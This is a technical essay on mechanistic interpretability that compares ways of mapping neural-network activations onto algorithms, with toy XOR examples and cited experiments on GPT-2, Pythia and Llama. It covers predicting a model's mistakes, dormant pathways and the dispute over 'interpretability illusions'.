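Another way to choose between maps is to consider what we want an explanation for. Geiger and colleagues, who accept any working map as enough for implementation, think that an implementation claim explains little unless it helps us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't studied. Their argument has three premises:

- We rarely want to explain one fixed set of behaviors.
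- A good explanation predicts new cases.
- A map that is foreign to the way a network works is unlikely to help with new cases.

They illustrate it with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. One possible explanation is that the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the inner state that we took to mean "these two are the same" means at most "these two faces are the same".

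### How far the premises hold

The first premise is clearly true of language models. We see only a small sample of what they do, developers keep training them, and a task like summarizing a text has no complete list of inputs. The premise is false of the toy XOR network, because it has only four inputs and we have tested them all. For that network, the argument gives us no reason to prefer copy-left, which fits under the identity map, to and-first, which needs a specially built map.

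The second premise is harder to apply than it looks, because all correct algorithms for a task predict the same outputs, on new inputs as well as old ones. Someone who only wants to know what a reliable network will output can use any of them, and doesn't need a map. Prediction can support one algorithm over another only where their predictions differ, which can happen for swaps that involve new inputs, for the network's mistakes, and for the effects of further training.

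We can test the third premise on the toy network by allowing noisy bits. A number above ½ counts as 1 and any other number as 0, so (0, 0.2) means (0, 0). The network still computes XOR. We compare three maps that each scored 16 of 16 on the original inputs, using (0, 0.2) as the base and (1, 1) as the source.

| Algorithm and map | Predicted output | Hidden layer after the swap | Network's output |
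|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-left, identity | 1 | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
| Copy-left, rotation of 20 degrees | 1 | (1.14, 0.61) | 0 |
| And-first, specially built map | 0 | depends on how we extend the map | 0 or 1 |

We can tell two maps for copy-left apart on the noisy input, but not on the original inputs. For and-first, we chose hidden layers for only 12 swaps. Infinitely many invertible functions agree with those choices but differ on new inputs, so the perfect score gives us no reason to expect the right output on new inputs.

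Some unrestricted map still passes on the noisy inputs. There are countably many inputs with finitely many decimal places, so the theorem guarantees a single map under which and-first fits on all of them. The third premise is therefore plausible only for maps that people find from a limited sample.

The argument also depends on what "foreign" means. Geiger and colleagues contrast foreign encodings with those "native to how the system works", but they give no independent way to tell them apart. If "native" just meant "successful on new inputs", the premise would be true by definition and couldn't help us choose a map in advance. They suggest that the argument may partly justify linear maps, but they expect researchers to need more complex ones too. We need experiments to find out which maps predict well.

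### New samples, new kinds of input and further training

The easiest test of a map is to try it on new samples of a familiar kind. Trained RevNets passed this test even when the networks they mapped were random, so passing it doesn't show that a map reflects how the network works. Sutter and colleagues leave open why their maps worked on unseen test data.

A harder test uses a new kind of input. In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps for the 410M Pythia model on unseen names, RevNets failed on the random network but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also scored reasonably high.

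The difference probably comes from how the two networks represent names. A random network gives each name an unrelated pattern of activations, so a map that has learned to identify "Juana" and "Kristi" doesn't identify "Dan" as a name. Training gives names related patterns, and the later layers learn to retrieve the right name. The map then only has to supply the order of the names.

In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues say that the map fails on new names, without mentioning that this happened only on the random network. On the trained network, the RevNet did better than the linear map, so the omission could lead readers to count the result against nonlinear maps by mistake. The test distinguished a trained network from a random one, but it couldn't distinguish rival algorithms because the experiment included only one. A more informative experiment would train RevNets for two algorithms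 that always give the same answers, and test both on unseen names. If both passed, prediction on new inputs would have failed to tell the algorithms apart.

There is less evidence about whether a map keeps working after the model is trained further. Sutter and colleagues followed a model through its training, but they trained new maps at each stage, so they didn't test this.

Suppose further training gives the toy network the other output rule for XOR, under which it outputs 1 when h1 and h2 differ by more than ½. Copy-left still fits with v as h1, but and-first drops from 16 to 11 under its specially built map. For one swap, we had chosen the hidden layer (5, 1) because both units exceed ½, which gave the required output of 0. But 5 and 1 differ by 4, so the output under the new rule is 1.

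Copy-left survives training because every swap of h1 produces a hidden layer that some ordinary input also produces. As long as training preserves those hidden layers and the right answers, it also preserves the results of the swaps. And-first's map relies on hidden layers that no ordinary input produces, and training on ordinary inputs does nothing to keep the outputs from those layers fixed. An alignment map describes only the network as it is now, and Geiger and colleagues add that to predict the effects of training we need to know something about how the system learns.

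### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether an algorithm's variables can help us tell which of a language model's answers are wrong. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- finding the name that a short story doesn't repeat
- judging whether a price lies between two bounds
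- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task, they took an algorithm, or part of one, from earlier research and located its variables with distributed alignment search, which uses linear maps. They then altered each task's inputs in two ways without changing what the task required. For example, they changed the currency in the price task and replaced the names in the stories with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese.

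Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. Suppose the model reads a story about Carla and Dan and answers "Dan", the second name. If it used the hypothesized algorithm, one of its internal variables should hold the value "second". We copy that variable's coordinates into runs on other stories, which the model has answered correctly. In a story about Ann and Bob, the model should then answer "Bob". We predict that "Dan" was right if such swaps usually work, and wrong if they usually fail.

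Huang and colleagues compared this method with two that don't use an algorithm. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer as a confidence score. The other trains a probe on the model's activations, for example at the last token of the prompt, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5.

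| Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| City prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Exam question with a distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
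| Longer Harry Potter passage | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Rephrased Harry Potter prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On unaltered inputs, its advantage was smaller or absent. In the price task, for example, it scored 0.907, while the probe at the last token scored 0.955.

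The variables were most useful when the inputs changed a lot. In one version of the city task, each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of answers right, and the best confidence score predicted its mistakes as well (0.933) as counterfactual simulation did (0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model got only 72% right, and the confidence score predicted its mistakes much less well (0.739), while counterfactual simulation did about as well as before (0.931).

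Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly on altered inputs, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two representations of a variable have similar IIA, we might prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes, which would give us a way to choose between maps.

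These results are good evidence that variables located with linear maps can help with prediction on new kinds of input. They aren't evidence that nonlinear maps would do worse, because Huang and colleagues didn't try any. Their method doesn't require linear maps, so researchers could use it to compare the two.

### Jørgensen's puzzle

Even with the simplest map, success on every input so far doesn't guarantee success on the next one. In the example from *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an abstraction in which the wrong input is the cause passes every test where the two inputs are equal.

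Jørgensen, who wrote the post, sees this as a sign of a fundamental limitation. Jørgensen thinks the goal of interpretability is to find out how a network computes its outputs, and perhaps to use that knowledge to make predictions. If we discover that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its output for any pair of numbers.

A commenter generalized the problem by numbering the tested inputs from 1 to n and constructing a second model that gives the same results as the first on those inputs but adds 1 to the result for every later input. An abstraction that fits the first model on the tested inputs also fits the second, but it can fail on input n + 1. Restricting the class of maps doesn't help, since the problem arises even with the identity map. Jørgensen finds this unsurprising and sees no reason for causal abstraction to guarantee anything about new inputs. Jørgensen also thinks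 researchers should work harder to find the assumptions that would make their methods reasonable.

One reply is that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs but fail on adversarial ones, and a commenter argues that we should still be able to explain the typical cases.

Li and colleagues developed a way to find such conditions. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, and then look for a large group of inputs in which about 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. In their logic puzzle, the classifier worked on unseen inputs, which confirmed that the group's boundary is whether "o1 and o2" is true. They added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a variable and found a place in GPT-2 where swapping it worked almost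 perfectly. Repeating the procedure revealed another variable, o1.

This method can improve an incomplete algorithm, but it can't solve Jørgensen's puzzle. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), every swap gives the predicted result, so both inputs fall into the same group and the classifier has no boundary to learn.

A better reply is to test inputs in which the features vary separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that what we can learn about a model depends on how we can interact with it. In their analogy, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetized, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in our data, we can't test whether a model represents them separately.

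In Jørgensen's example, the input (1, 0) serves the same purpose as the magnet, and an experimenter can easily supply it. But for a language model, nobody has a full list of the properties that happen to coincide in a test set. New inputs are therefore most informative when they separate properties that coincided before. The unseen names did this, because a map could no longer succeed by recognizing particular people.

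### Whether prediction makes the class unnecessary

If a map keeps working on new kinds of input, we might stop caring which class it came from. We could search through maps of any form, keep the best one unchanged, and test it on inputs not used in the search.

This proposal resembles a practical approach to interpretability that Nanda and colleagues defended in 2025. Their approach judges methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same tests but fail where it matters. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common pattern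 was generalizing from a single kind of data.

The objection applies to maps too. A map that works on unseen names might not work on rephrased sentences, so we have to choose tests that resemble the uses we have in mind. Prediction also doesn't automatically favor narrow classes. If we chose a class by the results for unseen names on the trained Pythia model, we would choose RevNets over linear maps.

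A more serious problem is that a powerful map can make good predictions by solving the task itself. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Dan" to the story about Carla and Dan. A RevNet might compute the right answer, "Carla", from the story and treat the variable as holding "first". After the swap, the model answers "Ann" to the other story instead of "Bob", so we correctly predict that "Dan" was wrong. But the RevNet detected the mistake as an answer key would, so we learn nothing from the prediction about how the model arrived at "Dan".

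Counterfactual simulation could therefore give a high score to the same kind of map that made random networks look competent. Unseen names make this harder, but a map that had learned to recognize names in general could still score well. Limiting the class of maps is one way to keep the map from performing too much of the computation itself, and linear maps can perform much less of it than RevNets can.

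Good predictions are enough for someone who only wants to catch a model's mistakes, and the class of maps doesn't matter, because an answer key would catch them just as well. Someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers also needs a reason to think that the model, rather than the map, performs the computation.

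## The view that a map must match the network's own use

If a powerful map can predict a model's mistakes by solving the task itself, we need another way to distinguish what the model computes from what the map computes. One strict view is that a map shows what a network represents only if the network's later layers use the information in the form the map gives it. On this view, if a map puts "the first pair matches" in one coordinate, the network represents that fact there only if its later layers read it from that coordinate to reach the answer.

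Different authors defend different parts of this view. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a state can carry a lot of information about something without representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no system uses them because of what they are about. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that the form of the information also matters, because a component can use only what its architecture lets it extract. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, want a swap to work if and only if the swapped part faithfully represents the concept in the model's own computation.

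### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a use criterion for language models in 2023, as one of three conditions. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, a part of a system represents a property in the context of a task if:

- The part carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- The part can misrepresent the property.

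Harding also co-wrote the paper by Geiger and colleagues in which any working map is enough for implementation. The two positions are compatible, because someone can be permissive about which algorithms a network implements and strict about what it represents.

The third condition exists because information alone doesn't allow for mistakes. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms over their eyes, who may at first reach left for an object on the right. That person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so measuring information can't show that the state is wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Shea wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, and Harding shares this motive. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the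 grounds that the two notions don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general.

Geiger and colleagues report Shea's suggestion that a representation could be a set of points in the space of a group of neurons' activations, so it doesn't need neurons of its own. This fits rotations well. They also cite Shea for the idea that we should claim to have found a representation only if it plays a central part in how the system generalizes.

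The third condition suggests a practical test. We put a wrong value into the supposed representation and see whether the system makes the matching mistake.

M*, Geiger and colleagues' circuit for comparing two pairs of bits, fails this test. D1 always correctly records whether the first pair matches, D2 holds the final answer, and the output copies D2. But if we force D1 to the wrong value and leave D2 alone, the output is still right, so D1 can't explain the circuit's successes or failures. In a circuit that stores whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, forcing either result to the wrong value makes the answer wrong.

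The change of variables described earlier makes D1 look like a cause. The new variables are B1, which equals D1, and B2, which is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, and so when the second pair matches. Setting B1 to 0 means setting D1 to 0. B2 is then 1 only when D2 is 0, so to keep B2 correct, D2 must be 1 exactly when the second pair differs. The output changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because of the new rule for D2. Changing that rule without changing D1 would produce the same output.

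Geiger and colleagues still see a sense in which M* represents the match. When the first pair matches, the operation that sets B1 to 1 leaves the circuit's behavior unchanged. A defender of the strict view can answer that the operation works by giving D2 a new rule, and that nothing in the circuit reads D1. For claims about representation, this answer seems right to the extent that D1 and D2 are the circuit's real parts.

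### What the next component could read

To test other cases, we need a more exact definition of "use". Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying a component of a network with a probe that has the same architecture. They applied this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word's activations to another's. A head gives a weight to every pair of words. Their probe computes weights with the same formula, but its parameters are trained from scratch to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which.

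They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. It did much worse on an untrained model, so training had made the trees easier for attention heads to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's weights with the ones that BERT's own attention heads compute. No head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. The heads might each capture part of a tree, and the paper leaves open whether BERT uses the syntactic information at all. The probe measures how much information a component could use, which is an upper limit on how much it does use.

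The toy XOR network shows the difference between what a network could use and what it does use. Its output is 1 when exactly one of its two hidden units exceeds ½. A probe that keeps this rule but can choose the two thresholds can extract the first bit by setting the second threshold so high that the second unit never reaches it. It can also extract the second bit or the XOR, but it can't extract a AND b. If the probe can choose its weights too, it can extract a AND b by comparing h1 + h2 with 1½. A probe that copies only the architecture has this freedom, so a AND b would count as usable, even though the network's actual output rule doesn't use it.

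Matching the map to the architecture also doesn't lead to linear maps in general. A language model's last layer reads its input linearly, so Pimentel and colleagues point out that their principle recommends a linear probe there. But earlier layers can read nonlinear codes. The small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues repeated their sequences correctly from an "onion" code that no linear map can separate into its parts, so the networks' later steps must have been able to read it. A test that allowed only linear maps would have rejected the code that the networks used.

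The choice of component also matters. If we treat all the remaining layers as one component, a probe of the same shape may be powerful enough to extract nearly everything, in which case the architecture no longer limits the maps much.

### Swaps that stay within ordinary states

Another way to make "use" exact is to forbid states that only interventions produce, since the network's response to them is arguably not part of how it works. Interchange interventions already take v's value from a real input, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem still holds because the layer as a whole can end up in a state that no input produces. A stricter rule would allow a swap only if some input produces the resulting state of the whole layer.

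This rule excludes some algorithms even if we allow every invertible map. And-first stores v = a AND b and then outputs (a OR b) AND NOT v. Under the rule, no map makes it fit the toy network, as we can see from two swaps:

- **Take v from (1, 1) into the base (0, 0).** The result must be some input's hidden layer, and it must have v = 1. Only (1, 1) has v = 1, so the result is the hidden layer of (1, 1). The coordinates not assigned to v must therefore be the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).
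- **Take v from (0, 0) into the base (1, 1).** The remaining coordinates are the same for both inputs, so the result is the hidden layer of (0, 0), and the network outputs 0. And-first requires a 1.

This proof relies only on the fact that the network gives the right answers, so the rule excludes and-first from every network for XOR. That includes the network whose hidden units compute a AND b and a OR b, which is about as plain an implementation of and-first as we could build. To test and-first, we have to turn "a AND b" on while "a OR b" is off, and no input does that. The same problem can arise whenever an algorithm's variables constrain each other in ordinary use.

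The rule would also discard most of the maps that work on real networks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. They prove that enough coordinate swaps will produce a point outside the ordinary region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The toy network's four hidden-layer states are the corners of such a box, so copy-left's swaps of h1 always produce one of those four states.

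Grant and colleagues also found departures from ordinary activations in experiments with three common methods, including DAS. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure is harmless to many claims if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. It can be harmful if it switches on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, or changes the network's behavior in ways the experiment doesn't detect. Whether it does harm depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway the swap uses.

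We could relax the rule to require only that swaps land near ordinary states. Grant and colleagues tried something similar by penalizing unusual activations when training a map on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The swaps moved closer to ordinary activations, and the map worked as well as before.

With unrestricted maps, however, being near an ordinary state guarantees very little. In our map for and-first, we placed the new codes at hidden states such as (5, 1) and (16, 0). We could have used (1.005, 1) and (1.016, 0), which give the same outputs and are within 0.02 of ordinary states. The theorem's construction allows this for any algorithm with its variables in a single layer. If an output is correct for some input, some unused patterns that produce that output are as close as we like to the input's activations.

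### Dormant pathways

An interchange intervention runs swapped activations through the network's real later layers, so a defender of unrestricted maps might say that every such intervention already tests use. The map can't change how those layers respond, but it can produce swapped activations that they never receive in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number.

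The network takes an input x, sets its three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in ordinary runs but would change the output if something changed its value. The third carries x to the output. The table shows two ways to make the network output 5 when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

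| Swap | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the third unit still holds the old number. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the swap spreads this difference over the first and second units, which activates the dormant second unit. Both swaps have a perfect score, but both also create a state that no input produces, because the first and third units are always equal in ordinary runs.

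Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds this name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and later heads, called name movers, read the signal and copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it made no significant contribution.

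Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then compared three kinds of swap by the average percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each removes. At 0% the swap has no effect, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
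|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation along the trained direction has a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminates most of the effect. These weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so they map at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. DAS can therefore easily find a disconnected part. The test sentences used new names and templates, so memorization doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

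The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It is also close to the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is the kind of evidence the strict view requires, because it compares what DAS found with what the later heads read.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think a real dormant pathway is an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. They also point out that ordinary activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part.

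Their main example is the copying network. Part of the third unit's direction also has no effect through the output weights. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20% of its effect. So the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful seems to fail their own test.

This result depends on how we carry out the test. Removing the disconnected part leaves a shorter vector that points along (0, 2, 1), and Wu and colleagues swap along it at this reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the vector's whole line, which requires restoring it to length 1. The base and source differ by 4/√5 along this line, and the output changes by √5 for each unit of distance, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5. Restoring the length therefore removes the failure in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the failure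 worse.

That doesn't fix the test, though. The network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of the dormant pathway's direction leaves only that direction, and the swap again gives 5. Both directions pass, so the test can't tell them apart in the network designed to illustrate it. In GPT-2, where the MLP's weights read hundreds of directions, the test gave different results for the two locations.

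Wu and colleagues also think that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swaps in the MLP changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of answers right without them. They take this as a failure to find anything, in contrast to the IIA of about 85% that they found in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a swap in a single component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. This reply is fair, but it makes the MLP result an example of a partial effect, not of a trained map with a high IIA for the wrong reason.

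The MLP can also be described as containing two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel, so that swapping only one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such a pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result about separate directions covers both descriptions. If effects add up, and the whole MLP has an effect of −8% while one direction has an effect of 47%, the rest of the MLP must contribute about −55 percentage points.

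Tanyel and Ayvaz propose replacing all the activations as the standard of comparison, because this involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed. By this standard, DAS with its usual training objective had too large an effect at most of the places they tested inside language models, including some where replacing all the activations had no significant effect. Anyone who runs DAS can make this comparison with little extra work. It works best when the two inputs differ only in the variable under study, since replacing everything also replaces every other variable.

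### Checking the later layers

If unusual states are sometimes harmless, we could judge a swap by its downstream effects. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* does this by limiting each downstream unit to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same output. If the model then loses much of its preference for the new answer, the swap relied on unusual downstream activity.

The experimenters planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, so that they could test the method on swaps they knew had used one. None of these pathways was active on any of the test prompts, so the models' answers stayed the same. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

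On this task, DAS mostly found the planted pathways. When the pathways involved units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps depended on them. DAS found the planted pathways less often on subject–verb agreement, and hardly at all in GPT-2, which has a strong signal of its own for agreement. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, a penalty for unusual downstream activity reduced the share of successful swaps that depended on the planted pathways from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Trained maps can therefore rely on a pathway that the model never uses, but a better training objective can sometimes prevent this.

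Distance from ordinary activations was a poor indicator of which swaps had gone wrong. On the "he" or "she" task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to land closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did. This is further evidence against any rule that accepts a swap because it lands near ordinary activations.

When the planted pathway pushed units out of their normal range, the downstream check correctly ranked a genuine success against one through the pathway 82% to 100% of the time. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, this fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations helped in some cases but was no better than chance in others.

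In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful swaps failed the check. This is only limited reassurance, because the check catches at least 80% of successes through pathways that push units out of range but at most 2.6% of those through pathways that stay in range. Some successes in Qwen2.5-7B were also suspicious. When the experimenters prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find and a few of the directions in which activations vary most, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement relied on unusual activity.

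Unrestricted maps can pass the check easily. The and-first map produces hidden layers such as (1.005, 1), which cause almost exactly the same activity in the output rule as an ordinary run on (1, 1), so limiting each unit to its normal range changes almost nothing. The map is still flawed, because taking v from (0, 1) into the base (0, 0) changes both hidden units, from (0, 0) to (1.005, 1), even though v is 0 for both inputs and shouldn't change. The output rule responds normally to this altered layer.

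### Why a class of maps returns

The circuit M* also passes these checks. All four combinations of D1 and D2 occur in ordinary runs, so no swap creates a new state, and the output copies D2 as it always does. A probe with the same architecture as the output component, which copies one bit, could read D1 as easily as D2. We rejected M* as an implementation of the two-match algorithm because changing D1 alone has no effect.

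But "D1 alone" assumes that D1 and D2 are the right variables. In terms of B1 and B2, the output does depend on B1, because it is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. If we change D1 and hold D2 fixed, we change both B1 and B2, and the two changes cancel. Someone who prefers B1 and B2 can therefore object that our test intervened on two variables at once, which is the same objection we made to their intervention on B1.

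In a physical circuit, we could settle the matter by seeing that the output is wired only to D2. A neural network's activations don't always divide so clearly. Makelov and colleagues note that even in their copying network, a rotation reverses the roles of the two pathways. In the new coordinates, the hidden layer is about (1.22x, 0, 0.71x), and the output is 1.73 times the second unit plus 1.41 times the third. The new third unit lies along the direction of the original dormant pathway, and the old third unit is now a mixture of a disconnected unit and a dormant one. Someone who accepts all rotations has no reason to call one pathway faithful and the other an illusion.

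Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. That is a good reason to exclude it, and excluding it restricts the class of maps based on the network's architecture.

We also have to choose which components' use counts. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that was disconnected from all later components. To call any direction disconnected, they had to pick three name mover heads, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. They could pick these only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads matter for this task. If they had included every later head, the whole residual stream would have counted as relevant, and the test would have excluded nothing.

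The strict view therefore can't replace a class of maps, because we need such a class to describe what the later layers use. It can still help us choose between maps in the same class. DAS found one direction in GPT-2's MLP and one in its residual stream, both with linear maps and the same training method. Researchers distinguished the two by replacing all the activations at each location and checking what the later layers used.
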